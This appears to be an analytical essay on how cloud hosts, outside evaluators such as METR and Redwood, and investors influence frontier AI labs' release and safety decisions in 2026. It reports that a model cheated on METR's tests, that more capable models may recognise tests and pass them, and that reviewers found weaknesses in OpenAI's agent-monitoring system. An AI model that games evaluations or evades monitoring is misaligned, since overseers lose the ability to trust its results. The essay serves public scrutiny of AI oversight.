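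Some of the partners' actions are easier to check than their statements. Mozilla, which also had early access to Mythos, reported that one Firefox update fixed 271 flaws the model had found. This is much better evidence than a quotation, because Mozilla had to confirm the flaws and change its code. The fixes show that the model was useful to defenders, but not that the access was safe. Bloomberg reported in April that a few unauthorised people had reached Mythos through an outside supplier's systems.

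Each extra partner may repair more flaws but is also another way for the model to get out. Suppose that each of 50 partners has a 1% chance a year of letting an outsider in, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%.

The restricted release could still be the right choice, since a public release would have given attackers the model on the first day. But Anthropic's choice of how many partners to include was also a safety decision.

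### GPT-6 Astra on Azure and Bedrock

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, two days after rating its hacking ability Critical, it said customers would also be able to use the model through Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock. OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon seems to have publicly questioned the rating or the launch. Both agreed to carry Astra, which suggests that they either thought OpenAI's safeguards were good enough or left the judgement to OpenAI. METR lists both among the companies with a published frontier AI safety policy. But Amazon's policy covers the models Amazon builds, so a model from another lab may never go through the same formal decision.

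Both hosts also had money at stake. Microsoft was already a large investor in OpenAI, and Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in it. Each could also expect the other to carry the model. If Amazon alone had refused, customers who wanted Astra would have gone to Microsoft, and the public would have faced almost the same risk. This is the "someone else will release it anyway" argument again, but cloud hosts have more power than employees because the lab needs their computers. They can also make a release safer without refusing it, by checking who their customers are and suspending suspicious accounts.

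### What outside evaluators agree to

METR and Redwood Research are a different kind of partner. They bring expertise and some credibility and promise to keep secrets, and in return they see models and records that outsiders normally can't. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't depend on the labs for money, but it still needs their permission to see an unreleased model.

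METR's terms have varied a great deal. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had "no editorial control", according to a METR post.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before it could publish. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for secrets, and it changed none of its conclusions (METR, 2026). It also reported that the model had cheated in more of its tests than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight".

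After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff disagreed over how much METR should see. Hindustan Times reports that Mia Glaese, a vice-president for research and safety, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. In the end, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

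A separate review that summer had stricter terms. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They had access to code, documents and some staff, but were escorted and used OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They did report finding several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

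Labs have a good reason to want redactions, because a list of the gaps in a monitoring system would be useful to an attacker. But readers can distinguish a harmless redaction from a serious one only if the evaluator can tell them that something important is missing. A lab that hides a bad finding will then at least look as if it is hiding something.

#### Anthropic's offer

In October 2026 Anthropic offered METR better terms. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in a few predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant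 control over what evaluators published, and that Anthropic had become more open during the talks.

METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. The lack of architectural details could matter a lot. OpenAI's three dismissed researchers had worried about architectures that would make a model's reasoning harder to read, and an evaluator that can't see the design might notice such a change only through the model's behaviour.

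Most of Anthropic's evaluators get much less access than METR, the only organisation at the highest of the company's three access levels. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit at the lowest level, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison is too generous, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner.

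OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are narrower than Anthropic's offer to METR. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, which is less than it had proposed. Another evaluator, Transluce, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. thezvi also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying a third evaluator, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that hoped to be bought by OpenAI would have a reason to assess its models leniently.

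Anthropic let METR see five passages missing from the public version of its February 2026 risk report, along with a draft of its internal review. METR still found, in its own review, that one section of the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic later gave METR more access, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. This is encouraging, though it is one example from a company that was trying to show it welcomed scrutiny.

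### What investors can do

Investors can influence a lab through its board. A director can ask for a model's test results and help replace the chief executive, but must normally keep what she learns confidential. Many large investors have no board seat. In 2025 the New York Times reported, from court documents, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board for a few months after the crisis of November 2023, and gave up the position in July 2024.

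An investor can also attach conditions to its money. When SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI in 2025, the amount could have fallen by half if OpenAI had not changed its corporate structure by the end of the year. An investor could similarly withhold a payment until an outside evaluator had checked a model. No frontier lab has disclosed a funding condition that requires such a check, though funding terms are mostly private.

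Investors who object to a release can leave by selling their shares, but this usually affects the lab less than refusing to buy new ones. Existing shares pass to another investor, who may be less worried, and the lab loses no money. If too few people want new shares, the lab raises less money. A large sale of existing shares can still hurt the lab by lowering the share price, because it then has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount.

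Shareholders of a listed company can also vote. At Microsoft's 2023 meeting, about a fifth of votes supported a proposal for a report on the risks of false information from generative AI. Such proposals are usually advisory, and outside shareholders can't win at all at some companies, such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

### Two funding rounds

On 6 January 2026 xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, above its $15 billion target, from investors including Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority and Nvidia. At the time, people on X were using Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. X said it removed illegal material and would punish people who used Grok to create it. It restricted the image tool over the following days, as regulators in several countries opened inquiries.

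The investors had probably made their decisions earlier, since the press had reported plans for the round in November, so the timing may make them look more indifferent than they were. None of them seems to have pulled out publicly. They may have objected in private, and some may have thought xAI could fix the tool in a few days, while their investment would take years to pay off.

On 29 September 2026, the day after news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The sale was still under discussion, according to unnamed people, and the talks had presumably begun before the cancellation became public.

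An employee who wants a launch delayed could cite this as evidence that caution need not ruin a company. The evidence is fairly weak, because OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and investors may have cared mainly about its growing revenue. New investors would also have gained little control, since $30 billion buys only about 2% of a company worth $1.4 trillion.

### Nvidia's interest in speed

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is the best-known partner of the labs to oppose a slowdown. In August 2026 he said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Weeks later he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

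Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wants American AI to develop "as fast as we can" but said companies should never ship anything unsafe or unready, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'*. He called speed versus safety "a false choice" and thought the market made new laws unnecessary, according to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*. 정 (2026) reported in *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법* that Huang regards safety as an engineering problem that companies can manage with good enough tests. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that if a lab's experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down".

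Huang and the people who want a slowdown therefore agree that a lab should hold back a model that fails its tests. They disagree about whether tests will still catch dangerous models as models become more capable. Huang's argument works well if testing reliably reveals dangerous models, but researchers such as Jacob Coxon fear that more capable models will recognise the tests and pass them. No evidence could justify Huang's figure of zero either, since nobody can show that something new has no chance of going wrong.

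Nvidia supplies most of the chips that labs use for training, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. It also invests in its customers. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* lists it among OpenAI's investors, and Newcomer's *Markets Shudder Despite Nvidia's Bullish Outlook, Signaling Rising Risk* described its "aggressive moves to finance its customers" in late 2025. If Nvidia invests $1 billion in a lab and the lab spends the money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia gets the revenue and keeps the shares. Its chip sales and the value of its shares then both depend on how quickly the lab grows.

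Huang may believe everything he says, and Nvidia would suffer from an AI disaster too. But outsiders would expect the head of Nvidia to oppose a slowdown whether or not one was needed, so they learn little from his opposition. They should be similarly careful with lab leaders who want one. A slowdown would cost those companies sales, but it might also stop competitors from catching up.

Huang resigned on 11 November after press reports about his personal relationships, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 22 November, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). Nvidia's shares rose by roughly a third in early trading the next day. Anthropic's shares, which had been on the market for less than a week, did not rise.

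### Anthropic's shares and the Axios report

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each. On 19 November, the first day of trading, they opened at $111.50 and closed 17% above the offer price. The next day they briefly fell back to $83 before closing at about $88, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Wipes Out Post-IPO Spike* (2026). They lost another 1.4% on Monday, when Nvidia rallied. On Tuesday 24 November, when Axios published its report on employees' doubts, they fell 6.6% and closed below the offer price, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026).

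Nearly all of Tuesday's fall in Anthropic's shares came before the stock exchange opened. *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels*, in The Business Times, reports that the shares were already down 6.5% in premarket trading. The Axios article could have caused that fall only if it appeared before the fall began.

Investors had other reasons to sell. Technology shares had been falling for weeks as people worried about interest rates, high valuations and the cost of data centres. One fund manager thought the company had priced its shares too high when it listed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. A filing late on Monday showed that Dario and Daniela Amodei had each sold about $280 million of shares to the underwriters days earlier. Morgan Stanley, the bank responsible for steadying the share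 price, had also closed the position it held for that purpose, according to *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

Economists usually try to separate the effect of company news from the movement of the whole market. They estimate how strongly a share normally follows the market, then subtract the move they would expect that day from the actual one. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 1.4% on Tuesday. If Anthropic's shares normally move in line with the index, 5.2 points of their fall remain unexplained. If they normally move three times as much, the market explains 4.2 points and 2.4 remain. Four days of trading was too little to show which assumption was closer.

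The remainder would still include the effect of the Amodeis' sale, anything else investors learned that day, and ordinary fluctuations. The shares had fallen more on the previous Friday, before the Axios report.

A fall caused by the report still wouldn't show that investors believed the employees. They might have thought the models were safe but expected new laws or delayed launches. Others could have seen the report as good news because it said Anthropic had far more powerful models than the ones it was selling. An economist would need many similar reports, each with an exact time of publication, to work out how investors usually react, but by 24 November Anthropic had been listed for only five days.
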